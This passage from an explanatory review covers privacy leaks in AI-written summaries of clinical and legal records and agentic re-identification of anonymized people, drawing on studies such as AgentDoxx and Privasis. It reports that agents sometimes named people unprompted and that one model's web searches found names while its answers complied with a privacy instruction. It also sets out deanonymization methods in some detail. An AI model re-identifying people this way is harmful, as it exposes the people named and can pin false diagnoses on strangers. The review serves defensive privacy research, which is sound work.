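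The training data may explain that failure. The anonymous hospital summaries leave names blank but keep other clues, such as the "Mr." in "Mr. ___ was admitted to ___". A model trained on these examples learns that revealing the patient's sex is acceptable, but the scoring counts it as a leak. The hospital summaries are also longer, at 375 words on average, so there are more places for a "he" or "she" to appear.

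### Two doctors write private summaries

Knowing how well a careful person does would make the leak rates easier to judge. Hughes and colleagues gave two medical doctors written guidelines and asked each to summarize 37 hospital records without revealing private information. Each doctor then checked the other's summaries for privacy problems.

The table shows how often a detail of each kind in the source also appeared in the summary:

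| Writer | Sex | Place | Name | Date | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The only identifier the doctors revealed was the patient's sex, through pronouns. It is hard to write a paragraph about a patient without "he" or "she", and most doctors never have a reason to practise avoiding them.

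Some of the accompanying text contradicts these figures. It describes both DeepSeek and GPT-4o as prone to leaking names, but GPT-4o has 0% for names in the table. It also attributes a 12% leak rate for places to Llama, but the 12.4% is in GPT-4o's row, and it gives Llama a 4% rate for ages, which the table does not include. The table's figures are at least consistent with each other, so they are probably more reliable.

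The doctors did better than every model, but 74 summaries is a small sample. They leaked no names, but their true rate of leaking names could be as high as 4%, so the difference between their 0% and DeepSeek's 2% could easily be chance. The gaps for sex (4% versus 26%) and places (0% versus 12.4%) are harder to attribute to chance.

The doctors' summaries also scored slightly higher than any model's for similarity in meaning to the hospital's own summaries, with 82.4 out of 100 against 81.9 for DeepSeek. On word overlap, they scored 16.2 against DeepSeek's 13.7. Word overlap this low for qualified doctors shows how differently two people can summarize the same record. Neither measure checks whether a summary includes the important clinical facts.

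### Five leaks against none

Hughes and colleagues also compared the two models that had leaked least, DeepSeek-Chat and the fine-tuned Llama 70B. Two annotators read 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written which, and a third person settled disagreements.

The annotators found personal details from the source in five of Llama's summaries and in none of DeepSeek's. If the two models were equally likely to leak, all five leaks would come from the same model about one time in 16, so this is suggestive evidence that DeepSeek was safer. The annotators also found seven summaries by each model that contained personal details that were not in the source.

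Raters preferred Llama's summary in 47 of 100 comparisons and DeepSeek's in 43, and liked both in the other ten. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but a difference of four comparisons is far too small to show one.

The zero for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the automatic scoring, in which its lowest leak rate with any method was 21%. If that were the true rate, the chance of 100 clean summaries in a row would be less than one in a billion. The annotators and the automatic detector must have been counting different things. For example, the detector looked for ages, while the annotators' question listed dates, sex, names, race and places.

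Ages can't explain all of it, because the published examples of leaks that annotators marked include some by DeepSeek, one of which reveals a first name. Either these examples came from outside the 100 pairs, or the third person overruled whoever marked them. The zero still suggests that DeepSeek's summaries weren't full of names, since readers would presumably have noticed. But it is weak evidence that the model never reveals a patient's sex, given the 16.3% in the comparison with the doctors.

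### What the leaks look like

Some of the leaks would be easy to prevent. DeepSeek correctly removed the identifying details from its summary of one refugee case, but then added a list of what it had removed, including "94 years old" and "Annette". A program that deletes everything after the summary would prevent this, as would a search for the person's name before release.

Pronouns are the most common problem and are nearly impossible to find by searching for protected values. DeepSeek wrote of a patient, "She presented with sudden-onset severe headache", and the fine-tuned Llama wrote that an appellant "has been separated from his wife". The word "wife" would suggest the appellant's sex even if the model had avoided "his".

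Two models given the same instruction can treat ages differently. The fine-tuned Llama described one person as "A 43-year-old female patient", while DeepSeek described another as "An elderly patient". The prompt banned all ages, so a strict marker could object to both. The vaguer description still tells a doctor most of what they need, and it fits far more people.

The annotators' disagreement over parents' illnesses arose from one of DeepSeek's summaries. It described a retired engineer who lived with a spouse, did not smoke and drank occasionally, and whose mother had had urosepsis and father heart failure. The prompt did not forbid mentioning occupations or illnesses, so the model followed its instructions and still wrote the kind of description that would identify Maria Keller to her neighbours.

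One summary by the fine-tuned Llama contained part of a patient record that Hughes and colleagues could not find in their fine-tuning data. It included the name Ethan Fraser, a unit number, admission and discharge times in 2140, a date of birth, the sex and the department. The researchers suggest that the model either invented the record or had seen it during its original training.

If Llama invented Ethan Fraser, nobody's privacy suffered, although a reader might believe the summary was about him. If it had memorized the record, it revealed something about a person unconnected to the document. Deleting every identifier from the source would not prevent that, and a checker who compares the summary only with its source would miss it, because the name isn't in the source.

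### Would these summaries meet the clinical standard?

Most of the leaks that Hughes and colleagues counted would not break the American Safe Harbor rule. Their private prompt banned any sign of sex and every age, date and place, and Safe Harbor is more lenient on all four. The two-sentence summary of Keller's note would count as a leak in their study because it contains "woman" and "her". The 47% leak rate on hospital records therefore does not mean that 47% of the summaries would be illegal to share.

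In the comparison with the doctors, the rates for the more serious leaks (names, places and dates) add up to 5% for DeepSeek, 3% for Llama and 12% for GPT-4o. These sums ignore overlaps and treat each rate as a share of summaries. Some of the places may also have been states, which a hospital can leave in. Still, the sums suggest that roughly nine in ten summaries or more contained none of the three.

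That is better than any model did on full notes at Texas Children's Hospital, where at most 65% of the edited notes were free of leaks. This doesn't show that the models in this study recognize identifiers better, because the models in Texas had to copy the rest of each note, whereas a summarizing model leaves out most of the text and most identifiers with it. Contest scores are a poor comparison for the same reason. With the private prompt, DeepSeek kept 98% of private tokens out of its hospital summaries, yet nearly half of the summaries leaked something.

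In other ways the test was easier than real use. A program generated the identities and GPT-4o wrote them into the text, so they were complete and tidy. Real notes contain misspelt names, initials and local abbreviations such as "TCH". Hughes and colleagues also excluded any kind of detail that occurred fewer than 20 times, and reported on only five kinds. The results therefore don't show how often summaries leak record numbers, telephone numbers or email addresses, all of which Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove.

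### Newer models

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The improvement from Llama 8B to DeepSeek suggests more capable models follow a privacy instruction more closely, so leak rates have probably fallen. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for clinical summaries by the leading models of 2026.

The same research team, Hughes, Ma and Aletras, returned to the question in June 2026 with *Investigating Privacy Preservation of Language Models in Legal Text Summarization*, a study they describe as preliminary. They again found that models often fail to keep personal details out of their summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that every model family tested leaked age and sex in summaries of single conversations, even though the summaries were supposed to omit personal details.

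The closest test of recent models is *Capable but Careless* (2026), which gives everyday computer tasks to fifteen AI agents. These agents operate programs on a user's behalf and are built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, the user asks for a quick update based on a to-do list. The update should mention Claire and Saturday at 11 AM but leave out another item on the list, a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. In the run used to illustrate the scoring, the agent included everything, so it got full marks for usefulness but leaked the biopsy.

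The scoring in this test seems sound. A second automatic judge agreed with the first on 99.8% of the scenarios, and people who checked 50 runs concluded that the reported leak rates were, if anything, slightly too low. But the task differs from a private summary of a hospital record because the request doesn't mention the biopsy or ask for privacy, so the agent has to work out for itself that the reminder doesn't belong in the update. A model could fail at this and still reliably leave out the biopsy when told to.

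## Can models protect whatever they are told to protect?

A client can tell a model to leave out anything, such as "everything about the merger" or "the address, but keep the city". Current models follow most of such an instruction, but often not all of it. On Privasis, Kim and colleagues' benchmark of invented private records, GPT-5 removed about 90% of the facts it was told to remove. It handled 70% of the records without error, but only 13% on a harder set.

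### Why an instruction is harder to follow than a list

Names, dates and record numbers have typical forms, and the words around them usually give them away. A fact such as Maria Keller's plan to sell her practice can appear in any words. Suppose the hospital tells a model to leave out anything about the sale, and her full file contains these sentences:

> She asks whether treatment can wait until she has signed the contracts in June. A vet from the mainland, who had come to look at the accounts, drove her to the appointment. She worries about who will treat the animals while she is in hospital.

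The first two sentences point to the sale without mentioning it. The third is about the practice but not the sale, so it should stay. To tell them apart, a model has to work out what a reader could conclude from each sentence and from several together.

An instruction to keep the town but drop the address can require removing only part of a sentence. A summary of "She lives over the bakery on Harbour Street in Kirkwall" may say only that she lives in Kirkwall. A program that removes street names would leave the bakery, which could still help someone find her home.

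Users can't avoid the problem by listing every sensitive detail in advance. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that an agent has to judge how much information a message needs to serve its purpose, and notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy. A model can therefore interpret an instruction sensibly and still disappoint the person who wrote it.

### When the instruction names the facts

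The Privasis test records are letters, therapy notes, financial reports and similar documents, averaging about 600 words. For each record, a program picked a few targets, favouring the more sensitive facts. A target could be one fact or a group of facts, such as everything about a person's job. The program randomly marked each target to be dropped or generalized (for example, from "3 March" to "early March"), and a language model turned these choices into an instruction. Many instructions also named facts to keep. The program chose facts that shared few words with the targets, so that it would be possible to follow both parts of the instruction.

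In the table, full success means that no target leaked and every fact to keep survived.

| Model | Targets removed | Records with no leak | Records with everything kept | Full success | Full success, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92% | 75% | 94% | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 74% | 93% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 72% | 94% | 70% | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76% | 58% | 90% | 54% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained for the task | 87% | 73% | 99% | 73% | 12% |

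All columns except the last refer to the standard set. The drop from 90% of targets to 74% of records matches the *r*^*n* formula for about three facts per record. On the hard set, GPT-5 removed 79% of the targets but kept only 16% of the records free of leaks, which fits seven or eight facts per record. Groups probably account for much of the difference, because a group such as "all employment details" can cover a dozen separate facts. Groups made up 87% of the targets in the hard set and 60% in the standard set.

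Kim and colleagues built the hard set only from records that a fairly good system of their own had failed on, so the 13% does not show how GPT-5 would do on difficult documents in general. Their system split each record into short pieces at natural breaks such as blank lines, then had GPT-4.1 find the pieces relevant to each target and edit them. The 1,042 test records on which it fully succeeded became the standard set, and the 1,149 on which it failed became the hard set. Some of the hard records may be impossible to get right, for example because a fact to keep gives away a fact to remove.

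The same selection makes the standard set too easy, since at least one system had already solved each record in it. If the two sets together are the whole collection, as their sizes suggest, GPT-5 succeeded on about 40% of it. That is probably a better estimate of its success rate than 70% or 13%.

Across the pooled sets, splitting raised the success rate from about 40% for GPT-4.1 alone to 48% for the system built on it. This improvement is much smaller than the one on the standard set, where the system scores 100% by definition.

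### What the models missed

More than half of every model's leaks were word for word, including 67% of GPT-5's. When GPT-5 was instructed to remove the employer from one employment letter, it deleted most mentions of the Royal Darwin Hospital from the body but left the name in the letterhead and under the signature.

Word-for-word leaks are easy to catch because a program can search the output for each protected value. This works only if somebody has listed the values, and a client who asks for "anything about the merger" to be protected hasn't listed any.

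A search would not have caught GPT-5's other failures. In a letter from a journal editor, it replaced the journal's name with a placeholder but kept the editor's email address, which ended in "jsal.org". The evaluating model correctly guessed the *Journal of South Asian Linguistics*. In another record, GPT-5 had to remove the time of a patient's last lithium dose from her email to her psychiatrist. It did so, but the email still said that she took a dose at 9:30 every evening, had missed none for two weeks, and had taken the last one about 15 hours before a blood test at 12:40 PM.

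### A small model that matches the large ones

Kim and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small enough to run on a user's own device, on 37,000 examples of records, instructions and edited records. Its full success rate on the standard set rose from 54% to 72.5%. GPT-5 scored 70.1% on that set, and on the hard set it scored 13.1% to the trained model's 12.4%, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

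The small model removed slightly fewer targets than GPT-5, but matched it by being much better at leaving everything else alone. It may have had an advantage on the standard set, because it learned from the output of the same kind of system that had selected those records. However, it also did well on a separate collection of texts rewritten by people, where it leaked in 10% of cases, the same rate as a model trained on that collection.

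### When the instruction is a policy

Companies often have a general policy on what to protect instead of a list of facts. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested whether models could apply such policies to 514 real texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. The 187 policies range from narrow ones, such as keeping instructors' names confidential, to one that covers all strategic business, financial, operational, legal and diplomatic information.

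The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 small facts that a reader could state or infer, and two annotators decided which facts violated which policies. After a model edited a text, GPT-4.1-mini judged which facts a reader could still infer.

| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking words and phrases | 39% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 60% | 69% |
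| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-5, two rewrites | 77% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini, two rewrites | 81% | 38% |

Masking worked poorly with every model, removing between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts. Rewriting removed more, but GPT-5 also removed half of the harmless facts.

GPT-5 removed a smaller share of the sensitive facts here than in Privasis, probably in part because a policy leaves more to the model's judgment. In one of the emails, an Enron trader asks for help financing a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos. A policy on investment details presumably covers the loan terms, but it is debatable whether it also covers the town and the number of apartments. A model that classifies such details differently from the annotators loses points. The two tests also use different texts and judges, so the gap between 72% and 90% doesn't measure the effect of the policies alone.

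GPT-4.1 nano removed more of the sensitive facts when it saw the whole text (64%) than when it received the text one piece at a time (55%). A later passage can show that an earlier one was sensitive. Splitting the text did help in Privasis, because that system looked for all the relevant pieces before it edited any.

### From rewriting to summarizing

Both tests require a model to return the whole document with changes rather than summarize it, which affects the scores. A summary rarely includes a letterhead or a signature, so leaks like the one about the Royal Darwin Hospital should be less common. Any summary of a contract also omits more than half of the harmless facts, a loss that would ruin an edited contract.

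Recognizing which sentences bear on the protected fact is just as hard when summarizing. A summarizer that misses the connection between the vet's visit and the sale has no reason to leave the visit out. Summarizing may even make leaks more likely when the protected fact is the most important thing in the document, because a summarizer looks for what is most important.

Since 2023, researchers have directly tested whether models keep secrets out of summaries. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark in which three people at a meeting discuss something a fourth must not learn, such as a surprise party or a colleague's health, and something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person and another colleague then join, and a model writes a summary for all five. The prompt tells the model to preserve privacy, but the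 model must work out from the transcript what is secret and from whom.

GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and left out the public information in 10%. Each model summarized each of the 20 transcripts ten times, and GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 16 of the transcripts. An older model, InstructGPT, leaked the secret in only 9% of its summaries, but it left out the public information in 64%, so its lower leak rate was probably largely due to incomplete summaries. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not help. It still leaked the secret in 40% of its summaries, and it left out the public information twice as often.

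All those models are obsolete, but newer ones still leak. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 office tasks involving email, documents and other applications, in which the rules on disclosure depended on the context. The agents leaked in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks. Repeating each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run understates the risk for a user who asks for several drafts.

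The agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17% of cases and social security numbers in 29%, but booking details in 77% and personal preferences in 85%.

A model can leak less if it considers the recipient first. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a planning step in which an agent works out who will receive a message and what they could infer from it. This step cut privacy failures by 53% to 80%, but it also reduced usefulness by an amount that varied between models.

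### Models that mention what they left out

Hughes and colleagues noticed DeepSeek leaving a name out of a summary and then including that name in a list of what it had removed. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) found that current models still make this kind of mistake. In one real conversation, a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant did so, then repeated the password in a comment explaining the change.

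The researchers gave 100 writing tasks to GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and four Chinese models. In the main test, the user asked for an item and then withdrew it with a remark such as "Actually, don't mention that one." About half of the outputs mentioned the change. A second model that saw only the output could recover the withdrawn item from about 13% of them.

Nearly all of those recoveries came from outputs that mentioned the change. When the researchers deleted the sentence about it, the number of recovered items fell from 303 to 24. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length lowered it only to 293. In the text itself, the models had mostly followed the instruction, but they revealed the item in a remark before or after the text.

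A client who wants a private summary usually names the forbidden subject from the start and never asks for it, which is safer than asking for it and then withdrawing the request. When the user had never asked for the item, the reader recovered it from 4.3% of outputs if the instruction to leave it out came early in the conversation, and from 5.9% if it came last. The rate on the same tasks was 14.7% when the user had first asked for the item. Someone who changes their mind about what to include should therefore probably start a new conversation.

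One of the five kinds of task was a summary for outside readers under a confidentiality policy. In ordinary conversations, 61% of these replies mentioned leaving something out, but only 10% did so in the summary itself. Many of these remarks are harmless, but even from one like "I removed the medical detail", a reader learns that there was a medical detail.

Zhang and colleagues also tested several remedies:

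- Telling the model to return only the finished text, with no notes or explanations, lowered recovery from 15.3% to 4.7%.
- Making the model put the text for the recipient in a separate field, and sending only that field, lowered recovery to 0.1%. But 18% of the requests then produced no valid output, mostly because of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
- Deleting every sentence that a scanner identified as a remark about the change lowered recovery from 13.7% to 1.3% in conversations, and from 13.4% to 3.1% when the model worked as an agent with files.

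The scanner had a list of the names for each withdrawn item, which a real user would have to supply. Even so, discarding everything around the summary before sending it is easy and removes most of these leaks.

### Leaks through the choice of words

A model can also reveal a secret without mentioning it or the instruction. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and asked them to write a text without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model could often guess it from the themes and phrases. In a report on an unrelated topic, for example, expressions such as "running out of money" and "sufficient capital" pointed to the secret. When the researchers told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, the models did this so thoroughly that their avoidance became a clue.

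*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect for hidden numbers. For most of the models that leaked, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a trained program could work out the secret from their outputs more easily when the instructions to protect it were more forceful. An ordinary reader of one summary presumably couldn't work it out, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a longer or sterner privacy instruction is safer.

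In both experiments, the secret affected the output because the model had read it. A hospital could avoid this by deleting the sentences about Keller's sale before the model reads her file, but someone would first have to find them all.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them a chance to work out what to omit, but it also creates a second text that can leak. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) compared the reasoning with the answer in 4,000 outputs from four models. In 11% of them, the sensitive conclusion appeared only in the reasoning, and in 10% only in the answer. In most of the rest, it appeared in both.

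Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave open-weight models the invented records of several people and told them not to disclose anyone's data to anyone else. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked when the reasoning was counted as well.

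Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) had found a similar result a year earlier, when researchers told models to replace real details in their reasoning with placeholders such as "address". The models still used at least one real detail between 19% and 78% of the time, and removing these details made the models less useful. This is understandable, since it is hard to plan how to leave out a fact without referring to it.

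Whether these leaks matter depends on who can read the reasoning. If the hospital sends only the finished summary, the recipient learns nothing from the reasoning. But some programs display the reasoning to the user, and others store it in logs that more people can open than can open the original file. Hiding the full reasoning is not always enough. According to *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in the summaries of its reasoning that Google's interface returned to developers.

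Otroshi Shahreza found that most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records as they reasoned. Searching the logs for a diagnosis in its original language can therefore miss these leaks.

### An office assistant that summarized confidential emails

A company can keep confidential material away from a model instead of relying on the model to protect it. In Microsoft 365, companies can label emails as confidential and set rules to stop the Copilot assistant from processing them. In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat had been summarizing labelled emails anyway. The company's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, said the emails were "being incorrectly processed". According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the rules had failed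 in two folders, including one for sent messages, and Microsoft later deployed a fix for customers worldwide.

The software around the model failed by passing on emails that it should have held back, so the failure is weak evidence of how well a model follows an instruction to protect something. TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reports that Microsoft also said the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorised to see". Copilot was summarizing users' own drafts and sent messages for them. But that assurance covers only the person who asked for the summary. That person might then have forwarded it without knowing that some of it came from a confidential email.

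## Can people be re-identified when every listed identifier is gone?

Some people can be re-identified even after every listed identifier is removed. In a 2026 test, the best AI agents correctly named nearly half of the people behind 822 interviews that contained no names, but all of those people had a public profile. When the same researchers tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews, mostly with ordinary workers, they found convincing matches for only 3.4%. The risk is probably much lower still for de-identified hospital notes that stay inside a secure research database.

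### Two routes to a name

One way to re-identify someone is through an identifier that the software missed, such as the "Ms Keller" near the end of Maria Keller's file, which reveals her surname. A leftover date or first name is usually harmless.

The other route needs no mistake by the software. A reader combines quasi-identifiers and matches them to outside information, which researchers call a linkage attack. It works because each detail shrinks the group of people who fit. Suppose that a country has 60 million people, half of them women, and that one person in 80 is aged 43, one in 2,500 is a vet, and one in 500 lives on a small island. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all four is

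60,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/2,500 × 1/500 = 0.3

Keller is therefore probably the only match, even before the attacker uses her diagnosis. If the text gives her age as "in her forties", the expected number of matches rises to about three.

Ford and colleagues also describe how patients might be re-identified through codes. A hospital may replace each record number with a code so that researchers can follow one patient over time, and somebody might work out how to turn the code back into the record number. A summary doesn't need to include such a code.

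One linkage test compared news reports that named patients with hospital discharge records from Washington State, which gave the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no names or addresses. A report of a road accident, for example, may include the victim's name, injuries and hospital. According to Palacios and colleagues, who cite the result, the test uniquely matched 35 of 81 named patients (43%) to their records. That rate applies only to patients named in the news, and most hospital stays never appear in the news.

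Attacks like this used to take expertise and a lot of manual checking, but AI agents that can search the web now automate much of the process. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeats a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. When the attacker knew very little about each person, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching program. In a separate test, agents sometimes linked a text to a person without being asked to identify anyone.

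### Scientists who talked about their work

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. The company had blacked out some details. The AI also asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project, and a niche project can identify a scientist as effectively as a rare disease can identify a patient.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent found the right ones for six of the interviews. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee for certain, and others were papers with several authors, which only narrowed the choice. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

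In the interviews, some speakers doubted their own technical skills or implicitly criticized colleagues, so being named could harm them. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the blacking out was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

A month later, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their agent named someone in 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In the other 22, it refused or gave no name. Nine out of 33 (27%) is close to Li's six out of 24 (25%), but both teams had excluded interviews that said too little about past research. Out of all 125 scientists, the rates are about 7% and 5%.

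Neither team had a list of the correct identities, so they could only judge each match by comparing the transcript with the publication or profile the agent had found.

### AgentDoxx: 822 interviews with known answers

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) solved this problem by inventing interviews with real people. They started from a Reddit forum where people say who they are and invite questions, and kept 822 people who had linked to a web page about themselves. A language model listed the facts on each page, such as the person's job, employer and projects. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview for each person, in which they answer eight questions about using AI at work and mention some of those facts in passing.

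The researchers removed all personal names and any other detail that would identify the speaker directly. A company's name could stay if the speaker worked there but not if the speaker had founded it. On average, 31% of the listed facts appeared openly in the interview, 22% indirectly, and 48% did not appear. When 30 volunteers tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

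Wen and Li then told AI models to identify each speaker. They tested 15 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning effort setting, and web search turned on or off. Models with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers hid results from the forum.

The five best configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. They were GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, two Gemini models, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The scoring was somewhat generous because a model could suggest several people and get credit if any was right. The program that checked the names also accepted similar ones, so "David Miller" would pass for "David Mitchell".

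The models' confidence ratings would help an attacker decide which names to trust. Across the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high or very high confidence.

Search helped every model tested both with and without it. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. With search, the hardest step was finding the right page. Once a speaker's name appeared in the results, the models picked it out 91% of the time, but even the best configuration got the name into the results for only 53% of the interviews.

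Success also depended heavily on occupation. Averaged over all configurations, models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, even though actors are more famous. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's university, research field and publications are all online and together fit one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

### Masking, false details and other defences

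Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations as attackers:

| Defence | Text changed | Speakers named, average attacker | Speakers named, best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Mask names of people, places, organisations and so on | 0.42% | 62% | 85% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 46% | 66% |
| Black out passages chosen by a trained model | 2.64% | 35% | 56% |
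| Replace identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34% | 57% |
| Tell the attacking model to protect privacy | none | 22% | 58% |

Masking, which Wen and Li did with Microsoft's Presidio, is closest to ordinary de-identification. They report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. The sample included only interviews that at least one of the 12 attackers had already solved, so the figure means that masking rarely protected speakers who were already identifiable, and it can't be applied to people in general.

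At least one configuration named the speaker in 506 of the 822 interviews in the full set. The sample also leaned towards easy cases. The best models named 97% of the speakers in the sample, while a model that names 48% of all 822 speakers names about 78% of those 506. If masking failed for 85.3% of the 506, attackers could still name about 53% of all the speakers.

The 85.3% may be slightly too low as a combined figure, because Kimi K3 reached exactly that rate alone. Either no other attacker solved an interview that Kimi missed, or the figure is Kimi's own, which seems more likely. With false details, at least one attacker succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews (69%), well above the best single attacker's 57%.

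Masking had so little effect because speakers mostly revealed who they were through ordinary descriptions, such as those of a role, a project and how long it lasted. Presidio looks for names and similar items, and few of those remained.

Replacing facts with false ones worked much better while changing less than 1% of the text. But the program worked from a list of the true facts, which a hospital would have to draw up for every patient. Some models also treated the false details as transcription errors, because they contradicted the rest of the interview, and still named the right person. The more basic problem in medicine is that a doctor who reads a summary with an invented diagnosis or occupation may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

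False details can also point to the wrong person. Even without false details, when a model found the right person in its search results but did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. This might link a stranger to an illness they do not have.

The trained model is a more practical defence. Wen and Li used records of earlier attacks, including the searches that had led to a name, to train a small open-weight model to recognise passages that reveal a speaker's identity. Blacking out those passages cut the average success rate of attacks to 35%, but removed about six times as much text as masking did.

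The privacy instruction had the lowest average, but a hospital cannot rely on it, because attackers write their own instructions. It is more relevant to an ordinary user whose assistant might name someone unprompted. It had little effect on some models. GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%. Other models followed it in their answers but not in their searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, but its searches had found the speaker's name for 62% of the interviews, and any search log would still contain those names.

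### How far does this apply to patients?

The speakers in AgentDoxx had all chosen to describe themselves online. More than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or chief executives, professors or actors. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as an estimate for the general population.

Their attack on Anthropic's real interviews is a better guide to how often ordinary people can be re-identified. A first pass over all 1,250 interviews confidently suggested a named person for 61 of them. The researchers then repeated the search up to four times for each of the 61, and generally kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. That rate may be too low, since the attack relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini rather than the strongest models in the later test. It may also be slightly too high, because a model can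 make the same mistake three times.

Some other tests also focus on identifiable people by design. *RAT-Bench* (2026) scores anonymization tools on texts built from US census records, and includes a record only if five indirect details would already identify the person with a probability above 90%. This is a good way to compare how well tools protect people, but it cannot show how many people in a typical collection need protection.

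When few people can be found, an attacker's suggestions also become less reliable. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. If *m* is the share of people for whom a match exists in the attacker's sources, then

precision = *m* × *c* / (*m* × *c* + *m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

where *c* and *w* are how often the attacker names the right or the wrong person when a match exists, and *f* is how often the attacker names somebody when no match exists. Suppose that *c* is 50% and that *w* and *f* are both 5%. If everyone can be found, 91% of the attacker's names are right. If only one patient in 20 can be found, 33% are right.

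An attacker can make fewer mistakes by declining to guess when unsure. Lermen and colleagues tested this by splitting Reddit users' comments into two sets and trying to match them. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their attack could find 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed would be correct. But each user had written at least 200 comments, which is much more text than a two-sentence summary.

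Agents with web search increase the risk that a stranger will re-identify someone. Tests that use them are also a poor measure of what friends and colleagues can recognise, since readers like Keller's neighbours can recognise her without searching.

### What the attacker already has

Hospital insiders have better sources than the web for identifying patients. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested how well someone with a hospital's own patient table could match notes to patients. They used notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and a table with each patient's date of birth, sex, race, address and, where relevant, date of death. They trained one neural network to read notes and another to read table rows, so that a note and its patient's row would get a high matching score.

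After the best of three de-identification programs had masked everything it recognised, the attack still picked the right patient out of several thousand for 9% of notes. Random guessing would have been right less than 0.1% of the time. But for each patient, the researchers had chosen the note that contained the most details from the table. An early version of their system, which took whichever note came first and could read less text, matched only 5%. The 9% may also include notes in which the program had missed an identifier, so it doesn't measure re-identification from the remaining details alone.

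Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, varied the information available to the attacker and kept the texts the same. They took 127 European Court of Human Rights judgments in which people had masked the personal details, and had a small language model fill in the blanks one at a time. For each blank, the model first searched a collection of background documents, then used what it found and its earlier answers to fill in the blank.

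The order in which the model fills the blanks could matter, because an early mistake misleads it on later ones. The researchers therefore ran the attack in several orders and combined the results by a vote that gave more weight to answers to which the model assigned higher probability. They also compared a version of the model that reasons before it answers with one that does not.

| Model | Blanks filled exactly, general background | Blanks filled exactly, original judgments available |
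|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, best single order | 12.1% | 44.7% |
| Without reasoning, vote over all orders | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| With reasoning, vote over all orders | 15.3% | 57.2% |

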